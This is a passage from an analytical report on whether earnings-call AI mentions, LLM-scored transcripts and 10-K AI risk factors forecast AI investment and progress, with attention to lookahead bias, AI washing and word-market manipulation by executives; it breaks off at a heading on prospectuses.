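The series would have been a poor guide to spending. It was flat for the first three quarters of 2024, a year in which the largest cloud companies raised capital spending by more than half. It jumped to 241 companies in the fourth quarter, according to *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing “AI” on Earnings Calls* (Butters, 2025). Butters then found a 13% drop to 210 in the first quarter of 2025, even though spending boomed that year. The next big jump, to 292, came months after Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had announced much larger budgets.

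Word counts may mostly reflect what is in the news. Estrada (2025), in *Earnings calls citing ‘AI’ surge in 2025 as ‘uncertainty’ mentions fade*, also asked Butters about the word "uncertainty". It appeared in 415 calls for the first quarter of 2025, when US tariffs were a major news story, and in 201 calls two quarters later.

The share of companies that mention AI also has little room left to rise in the sector that matters most, information technology, where it was 97% in the first quarter of 2026. Counting how often each company mentions AI would help a little, but that count would also rise when companies merely repeat themselves.

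Butters also compares share prices. Companies that mentioned AI on their first-quarter 2026 calls had gained 13.1% on average since the end of December, against 7.7% for the others. But the median gain was lower for the companies that mentioned AI, at 5.5% against 6.2%, so very large gains at a few companies explain the difference in averages. Much of the period also came before the calls, so mentions of AI on them cannot have caused the earlier gains.

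### One company in ten gives a number

Goldman Sachs analysts use a stricter count that includes only companies that quantify AI's effect on their business. On calls about the fourth quarter of 2025, 10% of S&P 500 companies quantified AI's effect on a specific use, such as writing software, and 1% quantified its effect on earnings, according to Fortune (2026). Two quarters later, the shares were 11% and 2%, according to Investing.com's *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026).

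Even these figures are hard to interpret. In Sherwood News, the Goldman team complains that many companies group AI with other automation, which makes AI's effect hard to separate. The share also depends on how benefits are defined. The Corner's *25 per cent of S&P companies already reporting measurable benefits from AI* uses a looser definition that includes revenue growth, new lines of business and cost savings, and its share is more than twice Goldman's.

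Even on Goldman's strict count, companies that quantified productivity gains had about the same earnings growth as other companies in the second quarter of 2026, and the small difference was not statistically significant. The gains may still be too small to show up in profits, or they may be anecdotes from companies that are no further ahead than the rest.

Meanwhile, actual use of AI has changed quickly. The same Investing.com article cites the Ramp AI Index, in which the median company's monthly spending on AI rose from $5 per employee in January 2026 to $12 in July. Over roughly the same months, the share of companies that Goldman found had a number to report went from 10% to 11%, so a forecaster who watched the calls would have seen almost no change.

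Surveys suggest that talk also overstates how widely companies use AI. Half of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broader share index, discussed AI, while Census Bureau data show fewer than 20% of US establishments using it. The comparison is a bit unfair, because most establishments are much smaller than a listed company. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Kalyani and Li put the share using AI at about one-third in February 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) describes a similar gap. Executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity, but its effect isn't clear in economy-wide data.

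Mentions of AI may be more informative when they concern a particular decision, such as hiring. According to Fortune (2025), Goldman economist Ronnie Walker found that companies that focused on AI when discussing their workforce had sharply cut job openings during 2025. This is again an association within a single year, and Walker found no such relationship across the whole economy. But when a company ties AI to its own hiring, outsiders can at least check the hiring.

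### Whether share prices move first

If investors can already tell which companies AI will affect, share prices may anticipate what executives later say. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. They measured weekly growth in the use of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling outside software. They then estimated how closely each listed company's share price had moved with that growth over the previous 26 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market, and called the result the company's agentic beta.

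They also distinguished two kinds of sentence in calls and filings. An "agentic mention" contains a term such as "AI agent". A "deployment mention" has a word for use or adoption, such as "deploy" or "implement", within 80 characters of an AI term. In filings, they removed risk factors, forward-looking statements and boilerplate before counting.

Share prices moved before companies mentioned agents. A company whose agentic beta was one standard deviation higher was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention agents in its filings over the next six months, an increase of about a quarter on the average chance of 5.5%. For earnings calls, the increase was 1.46 points on an average of roughly 21%. Deployment mentions also became more likely. The result held when Borri and colleagues looked at the change in mentions from a year earlier, so it doesn't come only from companies that always talk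 about agents.

But the predictions are weak for any single company. A rise from 5.5% to 6.9% still leaves the company very unlikely to mention agents, and the regression on agentic mentions in filings explains less than 1% of the variation. The finding matters more because it implies that some of what an executive reveals by mentioning agents was already in the share price, so a forecaster has to show that the mention adds information beyond the price.

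Borri and colleagues also calculated a broader beta, based on all AI use rather than agents alone. Companies with a higher broad beta later increased their capital spending faster, by about 9% for each standard deviation. The agentic beta was the one that predicted mentions, but it had no significant relation to investment after accounting for the broad beta. The companies that investors expected to talk about agents were therefore not especially likely to invest more, which is a good reason not to use such talk as a substitute for data on compute spending.

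On average, managers mention agents on calls about four times as often as companies do in the business sections of their filings. Calls leave more room for passing remarks, and lawyers review filings more closely, so some of the extra mentions probably have little substance.

*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert 2026) used language models to sort passages from earnings calls between 2019 and 2025, looking for companies that described using generative AI and for the investments that made it possible, such as data systems and cloud services. Industries that reported more use on calls also mentioned generative AI more often in job postings. Employers have less reason to exaggerate in a job posting than on a call, so this agreement suggests that careful reading of calls can detect real use. However, the comparison was between industries, so it doesn't show how reliable calls are for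 a particular company, which is what a forecaster usually wants to know.

### Saying the words on purpose

Executives know that investors like to hear about AI, and some overstate what their companies do with it, a practice known as AI washing. The SEC has brought several cases over it. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI ordering systems to restaurants. Presto had said its product removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when most orders still required human help.

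These cases all depended on factual statements that the SEC could check. An executive who calls AI an exciting opportunity ten times in an hour takes almost no legal risk and adds at least twenty points to the numerator of the dictionary formula.

Companies also adjust their language to the programs that read it. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang measured how many machines read a company's filings by counting automated downloads. After Loughran and McDonald published their word list in 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on the list's negative words more than other companies did. Kalyani and Li apply the same list to calls, where executives usually read their opening remarks from a script that is as easy to edit as a filing. If the invented retailer replaced "delays held up" with "we extended the timetable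 for", its score would rise from 0.25 to 0.375 with no change in the project.

Betting markets have given speakers on earnings calls a more direct reason to say particular words. On the exchange Kalshi, traders can buy contracts that pay out if a company's official call transcript contains a specified word. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 of these markets, covering 50 companies between April and December 2025. A week before the call, prices favored the correct outcome about 80% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.140, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

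A language model given only the name of the company and the word did worse than a coin toss, with a score of 0.264. Adding last quarter's transcript improved the score to 0.204, and adding recent news improved it slightly more, to 0.199. Combining the model's forecast with the market price gave 0.139, barely better than the price alone. Much of what executives say is therefore predictable a week ahead, partly because they repeat themselves, and a word that everyone expected adds little information. A forecaster could use these prices to identify surprises, giving more weight to a mention the market had put at 10% than to one it had put at 95%.

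The weakness of such markets is that the speaker decides who wins. On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly call by saying he had been following a prediction market on what Coinbase would say. He then read out "Bitcoin", "Ethereum", "blockchain", "staking" and "Web3" to get them into the transcript. Kim and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi, write that its process for creating contracts includes safeguards against manipulation, but the wording of a contract cannot stop an executive from saying a word. Armstrong was obviously joking, and his list did not include AI. But another executive could work such words into an answer without saying why, and a program that counts mentions would record them as ordinary business talk.

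### What stricter rules can remove

Researchers can count more carefully by including only mentions that describe something a company is already doing, discarding boilerplate, and treating figures as stronger evidence than adjectives. In the retailer's call, these rules would drop the sentence about exciting opportunities and keep the one about the AI assistant. They would also exclude Armstrong's list. Language models can apply such rules with more judgment than a word list can.

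Stricter counting rules shrink the sample. Goldman's 2% of the S&P 500 is about ten companies, too few to learn much about whether quantified effects on earnings predict anything. Looser rules leave more cases but allow more errors. For example, a rule that looks for words like "use" next to an AI term would count "Our customers use AI every day" as adoption, though the sentence describes nothing the company itself has done.

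Some empty talk will get through any filter. Presto's claim was specific, in the present tense and about a product already in restaurants, so a careful reader with only the text would have rated it as strong evidence. Exposing it required information about who was handling the orders. Companies also choose which true things to mention, and a project that failed quietly leaves no sentence to classify. Once researchers publish a stricter rule, communications staff can adjust their wording to it, as they apparently did with the 2011 word list.

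Better classification also cannot make up for companies missing from the sample. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period Kalyani and Li studied and held no earnings calls, so the sample has no transcripts from either developer, even though other companies were discussing their models.

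## Language models that score earnings calls for future investment

Word counts show how often executives talk about AI, but not whether they plan to spend more. A large language model can try to identify spending plans because it can interpret whole passages. In *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, Jha, Qian and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, to infer from each of 74,586 earnings call transcripts how the company planned to change its capital spending. The calls came from 3,878 US listed companies between 2006 and 2020. The researchers compared the model's answers with what companies later spent.

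### From transcript to score

GPT-3.5 could handle only about 3,000 words at a time, and a typical call runs to 8,000, so Jha and colleagues split each transcript into chunks of under 2,500 words. They instructed the model to act as a finance expert, use only the text supplied, and choose one of five answers about capital spending over the next year, with a one-sentence explanation. The model could also reply that the text gave no information.

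| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Increase substantially | 1 |
| Increase | 0.5 |
| No change, or no information | 0 |
| Decrease | −0.5 |
| Decrease substantially | −1 |

The score for a call is the average over its chunks. If a finance chief announces a substantial spending increase in one of three chunks and nobody mentions spending in the other two, the call scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. Companies that promise flat spending or never mention it score zero. About three-quarters of chunks and roughly half of all calls scored zero. The method can still use sentences that a dictionary program skips, such as the invented retailer's "We will not buy any new servers this year".

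To check the score, Jha and colleagues used a Duke University survey that asks finance chiefs how much they expect their company's capital spending to change over the next 12 months. They matched 1,338 calls with survey answers from the same companies. Finance chiefs expected an average cut of 8.9% when the score was below −0.2 and an average rise of 11.2% when it was above 0.2. The score therefore tracks average expectations well, but it explains only 1.4% of the variation in individual answers, so it is a poor guide to what any one finance chief expects.

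### What the score predicts

The main test is a regression, which estimates how capex varies with the score while holding other measures constant:

capex in quarter t+2 = β × score + controls + company effect + quarter effect + error

Quarter t is the one that executives discuss on the call. The call usually takes place 30 to 60 days after that quarter ends, so t+2 is the first full quarter after the call. Capex is measured as a percentage of total assets. The controls are current capex, cash flow, debt, company size and "total q", the ratio of a company's market value to its physical and intangible capital. Economists include q because share prices should already reflect a company's investment opportunities. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the quarter effect removes shocks that hit them all, such as the pandemic.

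In a February 2025 revision covering 74,429 calls, Jha and colleagues found that when the score was one standard deviation higher, capex in the next quarter was 0.055 standard deviations higher. That difference is roughly 0.09% of assets, or about 8% of average quarterly capex, which is 1.15% of assets. The score predicted capex for nine quarters. The extra spending over that time totaled 0.51% of assets, about 5% of an average company's capex for the period.

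The 2024 version reported a smaller effect, 0.034 standard deviations, and put average quarterly capex at 2.74% of assets. Companies report cash spending cumulatively within each fiscal year, and the 2024 version probably treated those running totals as quarterly figures. Averaging one, two, three and four quarters' worth of spending would inflate the mean about 2.5 times, close to the ratio of 2.74% to 1.15%.

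The result held when the researchers also controlled for eight quarters of past capex and recalculated q with share prices from up to five days after the call. The score therefore contains information that neither past spending nor the market's reaction fully captures.

For any single company, though, the improvement is tiny. An effect of 0.055 standard deviations can account for at most 0.055², or 0.3%, of the variation in capex. The result is highly statistically significant mainly because the sample is so large. The regression is also not a true forecast, since each company effect depends on the company's spending over the whole period, which nobody could have known in 2010. The controls leave out the company's own guidance, so the regression cannot show whether the score is useful once a company has published a dollar figure.

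### Whether the model already knows the outcome

GPT-3.5's training text ran to September 2021, after every call in the main sample. The model might have seen news of what a company later spent and used it when scoring an old transcript. The instruction to use only the supplied text doesn't rule this out. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) devised a test for this lookahead bias in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* and revised it in June 2026. They repeated the capex exercise on 106,994 calls from 2006 to 2020, using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whose training text ends in December 2023.

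Their test starts with a separate question that contains no transcript. It gives the company's name, its ticker and a quarter, and asks whether capex rose or fell from the quarter before. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could read off the probability of each answer:

recall = P(up) + P(down)

Gao and colleagues' measure, lookahead propensity, is near 1 when the model confidently gives a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown". It does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a confident error also counts as high recall.

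Amazon's call of April 30, 2020 shows the problem. In the excerpt Gao and colleagues print, executives said Covid-related costs could reach $4 billion or more in the second quarter, for things like protective equipment, higher wages and testing. Llama predicted a slight increase in capex and cited the spending on safety. But most of those are running costs, not capex, so the passage gives little support for the prediction. When the researchers asked Llama about Amazon's capex in the third quarter of 2020 without showing it any transcript, it gave "up" a probability of about 97%.

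Gao and colleagues report that Amazon's capex did rise, from 5.5% of its assets in the second quarter to 9.0% in the third, an increase of more than 60%. But these figures look like running totals for the year. If they are, Amazon spent around 3.5% of its assets in the third quarter, up from an average of 2.75% in each of the first two, which is a much smaller increase. Either way, a researcher testing the method on this call would count the prediction as correct without knowing whether it came from the transcript or from the model's training data.

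Gao and colleagues looked for the same problem across the whole sample by adding two terms to the regression: recall, and the score multiplied by recall. The score should predict capex equally well at high and low recall if the model uses only the transcript, but better at high recall if the model also draws on memory.

A one-standard-deviation rise in recall increased the score's effect by about 12%. The interaction between recall and the score had a t-statistic of 2.01. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 as statistically significant.

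This is evidence, but not proof, that memory contributed to Llama's forecasts. The t-statistic only just passes the usual threshold. Another possible explanation is that models recall more about heavily covered companies, whose executives may also describe their plans more clearly. The score would then work better for those companies even without any leak. Gao and colleagues stress that their test can detect contamination but cannot measure how much there is.

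They then repeated the test on 6,744 calls whose outcomes came after the model's training cutoff. The interaction was no longer significant (t-statistic of 1.35). This fits the memory explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because recall was below 0.00001 for every call and so barely varied.

In the later sample, even tiny differences in how far the model leaned towards "up" predicted capex (t-statistic of 2.98), although the model could not have seen the outcomes. The regression compared companies within the same industry, so the model may simply have a general idea of which companies invest heavily. Some of the measured recall could be this kind of background knowledge.

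### How much of the result survives

Most of the score's estimated effect probably doesn't come from the model's memory. Recall was below 0.2 for 96% of the calls in the main sample. The estimated effect was 0.547 overall and 0.534 where recall was zero, which suggests that memory accounts for 2% or 3% of the average effect. The 2% or 3% figure may be too low, because a full transcript gives a model many more cues than a name and a date.

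For calls with outcomes after the cutoff, the score alone still predicted capex, with a t-statistic of 3.44, but its coefficient fell from 0.547 to 0.230. Capex was also lower and less varied in that period. Measured in standard deviations, the effect had a smaller drop of roughly 30%, from about 0.07 to 0.05. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the later regression also used industry effects instead of company effects.

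Jha and colleagues had run their own test on 10,609 calls from late 2021 to the end of 2022, after GPT-3.5's cutoff. The effect in those calls was between 0.036 and 0.067 standard deviations, no smaller than in their main sample. Together, these results suggest that memory inflated the original finding by between a few percent and a third, but did not create it.

### Masking, waiting and dated text

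A simple remedy is to mask the transcript by replacing names with placeholders. Jha and colleagues did this for a random tenth of their sample. The score's coefficient hardly changed, but its t-statistic fell to 1.88, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. They attributed the drop to the smaller sample and to the masking, which left many sentences almost unreadable.

Masking keeps a model from using its memory of a company, but it also removes useful information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. The layoffs suggest deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but may suggest disciplined management at a very profitable technology company. Masking the name and the number makes the two announcements identical.

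Wu and colleagues compared scores from original and masked transcripts of calls held after their model's training cutoff, so memory of the outcome could not help. The original transcripts' scores predicted credit-rating downgrades better than the masked ones. In a regression for capex that included both scores, the original had a coefficient of 0.043 and the masked version 0.033. A drop in accuracy after masking therefore doesn't show that the lost accuracy came from memory.

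Masking does not reliably hide the company either. In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) removed company names, tickers and people's names from 327 transcripts and asked a 27-billion-parameter model which company each came from. The model gave the exact ticker for 66% of the transcripts.

Testing only on outcomes after the training cutoff is much cleaner, but it leaves little data. Jha and colleagues had five quarters of calls and Gao and colleagues had three, too few to include both a boom and a slump. Researchers also have to wait for new outcomes with every new model. Lookahead bias does not affect a forecast made today about next year, since nobody has yet written about the outcome, but a forecaster using the newest model has almost no track record free of that bias to judge it by.

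Researchers can also train models only on text from before a given date. Gao and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Bryan Kelly and others that trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) filtered by date. Training such models is expensive, and this one is less than a tenth the size of the Llama model. Using an older model, as Matera did, is cheaper, though Matera's paper gives both 2014 and 2017 as the end date of that model's training text. Older models also tend to be worse at interpreting text. When Jha and colleagues put scores from GPT-3.5 and RoBERTa, a 2019 model, into the same regression, RoBERTa's score had an effect of 0.020 standard deviations, compared with 0.033 for GPT-3.5's.

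### Whether calls add to public financial data

A transcript can predict an outcome without adding information to the company's accounts. Matera's is the stronger of the two recent tests of whether transcripts add any. Its baseline included the company's accounts, the latest earnings surprise and the share price reaction on the day of the call. Adding the text typically reduced the mean squared error by 6% to 13% for both analysts' forecasts and later earnings. Squaring the errors exaggerates the gain, and the typical error fell by only about 3% to 7%.

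Matera masked every number in the transcripts, so the improvement came from wording alone. But the baseline did not include management guidance. Executives who are about to give a strong forecast probably also sound more positive, so a forecaster who already has the guidance figure might gain less from the wording.

Efe and colleagues found no clear gain from using the words of earnings calls to predict a different outcome, financial restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. They compared 109 calls that came before restatements with 218 calls by similar companies. A model that used only the words ranked the restating company above a comparison company 62.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A model that used only public information, such as company size, losses, late filings and changes of auditor, did so 65.1% of the time. Adding the words to the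 public information did not improve the ranking, but the sample is small, and the range of uncertainty runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 11.

The two findings are compatible. Most restatements correct honest errors, and managers often don't know about an error when they speak, so there is often no sign of it in their language. Managers know their spending plans, so earnings calls should help more in forecasting capex than in predicting restatements.

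### Thousands of companies and a handful

These studies estimate averages in which every call counts equally. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which dominate AI spending, could have supplied at most 240 of the 74,586 calls, or 0.3%, so the average would hardly change even if the score failed completely for all four. It may do worse for them, because Jha and colleagues found that it predicted total investment less well in industries dominated by a few companies and, in most versions of the test, at larger companies.

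A five-step scale is also too coarse for companies whose spending is growing this fast. A model would probably have rated Alphabet's promise of a "significant increase" in 2026 as "increase substantially", the highest answer, whether spending then rose by 30% or doubled. The score is more useful for companies that publish no dollar guidance, such as smaller makers of cooling and electrical equipment. Their expansion plans might show whether data center construction can speed up, though none of these studies tested this use of the score.

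Backtests on the four giants would be especially unreliable because the press covers them heavily. Average recall in the capex study peaked in 2020 and 2008, both years of intense business news. Llama showed 97% recall for Amazon, and at that level Gao and colleagues' estimates imply that the score's effect is nearly twice as large as with no recall. The same model would probably do much better on old Amazon or Microsoft calls than on new ones.

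These studies examine investment, earnings, share prices, credit ratings and restatements, not what AI models can do. Data on those outcomes are plentiful and published regularly. A similar study of capabilities would need a long list of dated model releases with clearly defined abilities. Without other variables to reduce the noise, detecting an effect of 0.055 standard deviations takes about 1,300 observations, and frontier AI companies release only a few major models a year.

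## AI risk factors in annual reports

AI warnings in 10-K risk factors are now common enough to study in bulk, but they are weak predictors of AI progress. Companies have mostly added them after the relevant product, law or incident became public. So many companies now include them that a reader learns little about any one company from its warning. Specific changes in a company's wording look more promising.

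### The rise in AI warnings

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering the reporting years 2020 to 2024. A search for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot" found about 50,700 distinct sentences. The researchers checked 385 random matches by hand and found only two unrelated to AI, but this check could not show how many AI passages the search had missed.

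The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to just over 43% for 2024. Most of the increase came after 2022, when the share was still about 6%. These figures are easy to confuse with the share of companies that mentioned AI anywhere in the report, which is higher:

| Reporting year | Companies mentioning AI anywhere | Average AI sentences in their reports |
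|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13.0% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 17.1% | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 18.9% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 34.9% | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 50.6% | 9.3 |

The timing suggests that companies were reacting to events. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Most companies file their annual reports in February or March of the following year, so ChatGPT was already famous when they wrote their 2022 reports. Yet the share mentioning AI barely rose in those reports and jumped only in the 2023 reports, which most companies filed in early 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. A forecaster who relied on 10-Ks would have noticed the generative AI boom very late.

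Other researchers get different percentages because they use different samples and definitions, so mixing the series would produce false trends. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) covers only the S&P 500, where 444 companies mentioned AI in their 10-Ks for 2024, up from 55 for 2019. The study of AI passages by Cao and colleagues, discussed earlier, found AI risk factors at only 7% of about 4,200 companies in 2023.

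Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 AI risk sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies. The sample consisted of the 10 largest US technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers labeled each sentence independently and then settled their disagreements. Legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, were the most common, followed by competitive risks.

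Much of the text in all three groups was boilerplate, although the researchers did not measure how much. Meta, for example, wrote that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services", which almost any company could have written. The IT services company Cognizant was more specific, warning that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profit margins, an effect an investor could later look for in its accounts.

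None of the 50 companies warned about dangerous AI capabilities or about AI displacing workers, but this doesn't show that they were unaware of these risks. Google had published a framework for testing its models for dangerous capabilities in May 2024, months before its parent, Alphabet, filed its report for that year. Companies only have to disclose risks that matter to their business or investors, so they can leave out harms that fall mainly on other people. Risk factors are therefore a poor source for forecasting capabilities or safety commitments.

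### Why companies add the same warnings

Risk factors help shield a company from lawsuits, so its lawyers have little reason to leave AI out. According to Harvard Magazine (2019), companies include even tiny details for fear of being sued over an omission, and many print nearly identical reports year after year.

Once competitors warn about AI, a company that doesn't is harder to defend, because a plaintiff can cite the competitors' reports as evidence that the danger was foreseeable. This gives lawyers good reason to copy other companies' warnings. The Bloomberg Government article, by consultants who work on securities cases, advises lawyers to monitor AI disclosures for emerging benchmarks. Copying could help explain why 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors for 2024 but not in the description of their business.

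Regulators also push companies to disclose more. Earlier studies cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity risks after the SEC issued guidance on them. SEC officials called for more specific AI disclosures in 2024, so some of that year's increase in AI risk disclosures may be a response to those calls rather than to new dangers.

Many companies are guarding against lawsuits over ordinary AI disclosures, though such suits were still rare at the start of 2026. According to Bloomberg Government, the SEC had brought 23 AI-related actions in federal court since 2000, and only three involved public companies.

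### Correlations with a one-year gap

The best evidence that AI passages contain real information comes from *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, another version of the study by Cao, Liu and colleagues. They searched 10-Ks from 2010 to 2023 for AI terms and used ChatGPT to check whether the passage of about 800 words around each term was really about AI.

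Companies with more AI staff were more likely to include a passage about AI in their risk factors. An extra percentage point in the share of employees whose résumés list AI skills was associated with a 0.6-percentage-point higher chance of an AI passage the following year, compared with an average chance of 9.4%. The paper's abstract describes this staffing measure as job postings, but the analysis uses résumés. The link with staffing is decent evidence that companies don't add these passages simply because other companies do. It also means that a passage often confirms AI work already under way, which a forecaster might have spotted earlier from hiring.

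Cao and colleagues then compared AI passages in one year's filings with company results in the next. Companies with AI passages had about 16% higher sales and 14% more employees than otherwise similar companies, and their capital spending was higher by about 6% of the sample average. The researchers describe this as predicting growth. However, the sales and employment regressions compare levels and don't account for a company's sales or workforce in the year of the filing, so companies that were already this much larger than their peers would produce the same result without growing.

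One detail supports this doubt. Companies that described using AI to cut costs had roughly 26% more employees the next year than similar companies without such passages. The likely explanation is that companies with large workforces write about automation more because they have more to gain from it. The use of AI to cut costs probably didn't cause the difference in employee numbers.

The result for AI warnings has the same weakness. Companies with an AI risk factor had more volatile shares the following year. Volatility unrelated to the wider market was higher by roughly 9% of the average, and options that pay out after a large fall were relatively more expensive. But volatile companies tend to stay volatile, and the regression leaves out volatility in the year of the warning, so the shares may have been just as volatile before then. In their own summary, *What Firms Disclose About Their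 Use of AI* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers write that AI disclosures "correlate with" higher risk, which is more accurate than the paper's "predicts".

All these results are correlations with a one-year gap, and Cao and colleagues did not check whether any of them improved on a naive forecast, such as one that assumes last year's volatility will continue. The relationship may also have weakened now that AI warnings are routine. About 60% of the warnings in the study date from 2022 and 2023, when fewer than 8% of companies in the sample had one.

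### Changes in wording

When most companies carry similar warnings, a change in one company's text may be more informative than the text itself. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones, then tracked how the companies' shares performed.

Over the following year, companies that had changed their reports a lot underperformed those that had changed them little by 0.34% to 0.58% a month. For changes to risk factors alone, the gap was 1.88% a month after adjusting for common patterns in share returns. That estimate is imprecise, as its t-statistic of 2.76 implies a plausible range of about 0.5% to 3.2%. Changes in wording also predicted lower earnings and more bankruptcies.

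This result is much closer to a forecast than the results on AI passages, because the researchers grouped companies using text already public and then measured later returns. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, so investors seem to have overlooked the changes.

One example of a useful change comes from Baxter, a medical products company. Its earlier reports warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. In February 2010 it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and mentioned recalls 50% more often than the year before. Ten weeks later, The New York Times reported that Baxter was recalling the pump. The shares fell more than 20% around the news. Baxter is a hand-picked example, but the averages cover listed companies in general.

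Cohen and colleagues classed 86% of the changes as negative in tone. They suggest this is partly because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. The legal pressure that fills reports with boilerplate can therefore also produce useful signals, because it gives lawyers a strong reason to edit a paragraph they have left alone for years when a vague danger becomes specific.

*S&P 500's Automation Anxieties* (Greaves, 2025), published by the research institute Autonomy, compared the risk factors that S&P 500 companies had filed by May 2025 with those in their previous 10-Ks. About 380 companies had added or expanded text about AI. Because so many did, a change in AI text barely distinguishes one company from the rest. Suppose 50 of the 500 companies will suffer a serious AI-related loss next year, and all 50 are among the 380. Learning that a company had changed its text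 would then raise its estimated chance of a loss from 10% to only 13%.

Less common changes could be more useful. Greaves counted 57 companies that had added or expanded text about AI failing to deliver its intended benefits, and 56 that had done the same with text about outside suppliers of AI. Greaves did not test whether these companies later had more trouble, but published the extracts, which other researchers could use to test this.

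The number of companies citing the EU's AI Act as a risk rose from 21 in the earlier reports to 67 in the later ones. Most of these companies filed the earlier report before the EU adopted the law in June 2024 and the later one afterward. Most of the mentions therefore came after adoption, and more than three years after the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, but before most of its obligations took effect. A forecaster would have learned about the law sooner by following the EU legislature, but the filings could still help identify which companies expect it to affect them.

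### A risk that had already occurred

A company can also warn that something might happen when it already has. In December 2015 The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook users' data from the developer of a personality quiz. In February 2017 Facebook warned in its 10-K that if outside developers had poor security practices, users' data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed". It repeated or referred back to the warning in three quarterly reports and in its next 10-K. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data, and Facebook's shares fell by nearly 7% on the next trading day.

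Shareholders sued, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled that they had adequately alleged that Facebook's warnings about data misuse were misleading because the company knew misuse had already happened. One judge dissented on this point, according to the court's summary in Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). The court was deciding whether the case could continue and did not find that Facebook had committed fraud. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it without a decision. In February 2026 the trial court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed the claim about the original misuse to proceed in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026).

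The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Facebook in the case, argues that risk factors are inherently forward-looking and that reasonable investors don't read them as statements about the past. This is a serious objection to holding Facebook liable, but it doesn't help forecasters. If readers can't tell from a warning whether the event has already happened, they can't treat the warning as an early signal.

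The case also shows how a backtest can go wrong. The Guardian had reported the misuse 14 months before the February 2017 warning, but a researcher who matched the warning with the March 2018 scandal would record a successful prediction with 13 months of lead time. The warning did come before the share price fell, so it could still count as a prediction if the researcher is trying to predict the financial consequences of the misuse rather than the misuse itself.

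The ruling gives companies a reason to admit when a risk has already occurred, but they can do so without revealing much. In its 10-K for 2023, Meta (formerly Facebook) listed 24 things that could reduce the use of its products. It added that "certain of these factors have negatively affected user retention, growth, and engagement", but didn't say which ones.

### Dating Meta's AI warnings

Meta is now a large AI developer, so its reports are a small test of whether AI warnings come early. Some of the wording has hardly changed since the report at issue in the lawsuit. In its reports for 2016 and 2023, Meta warned that people might not find its products "useful, reliable, and trustworthy", and that there could be "improper access to or disclosure of" user data. Meta added the warning about generative AI later. The table compares this and two other AI warnings with related events.

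| Meta's warning | Report | Related event | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiatives using generative AI may be unsuccessful or discontinued | 2023, filed February 2024 | Meta launched its AI assistant and celebrity chatbots in September 2023 | Launch, by about four months |
| The same warning | 2023, filed February 2024 | Meta withdrew the celebrity chatbots in mid-2024 | Warning, by about six months |
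| Meta may be unable to see or control how others use its AI | 2024, filed January 2025 | Meta released Llama 2 for others to download and adapt in July 2023 | Release, by 18 months |
| AI may not improve Meta's products or profits | 2024, filed January 2025 | Meta forecast a large increase in capital spending in January 2025 | Same month |

These dates are for the reports in which the warnings appear. If Meta had carried a warning over from an earlier report, the gap between the launch and the warning would be shorter, or the warning might have come before the launch.

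Both warnings that relate to a product launch appeared in reports published after that launch, so they would not have helped anyone predict it. The warning about generative AI came before Meta dropped the celebrity chatbots, but it was a weak signal because it was one item in the list of 24, included no product name or date, and would have fitted the failure of almost any AI feature.

The last row matters most for forecasting compute. Meta's capital spending nearly doubled soon after the warning, so a reader who took the warning as a sign that Meta was losing confidence in AI would have wrongly expected spending to slow.

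## The SpaceX and Anthropic prospectuses

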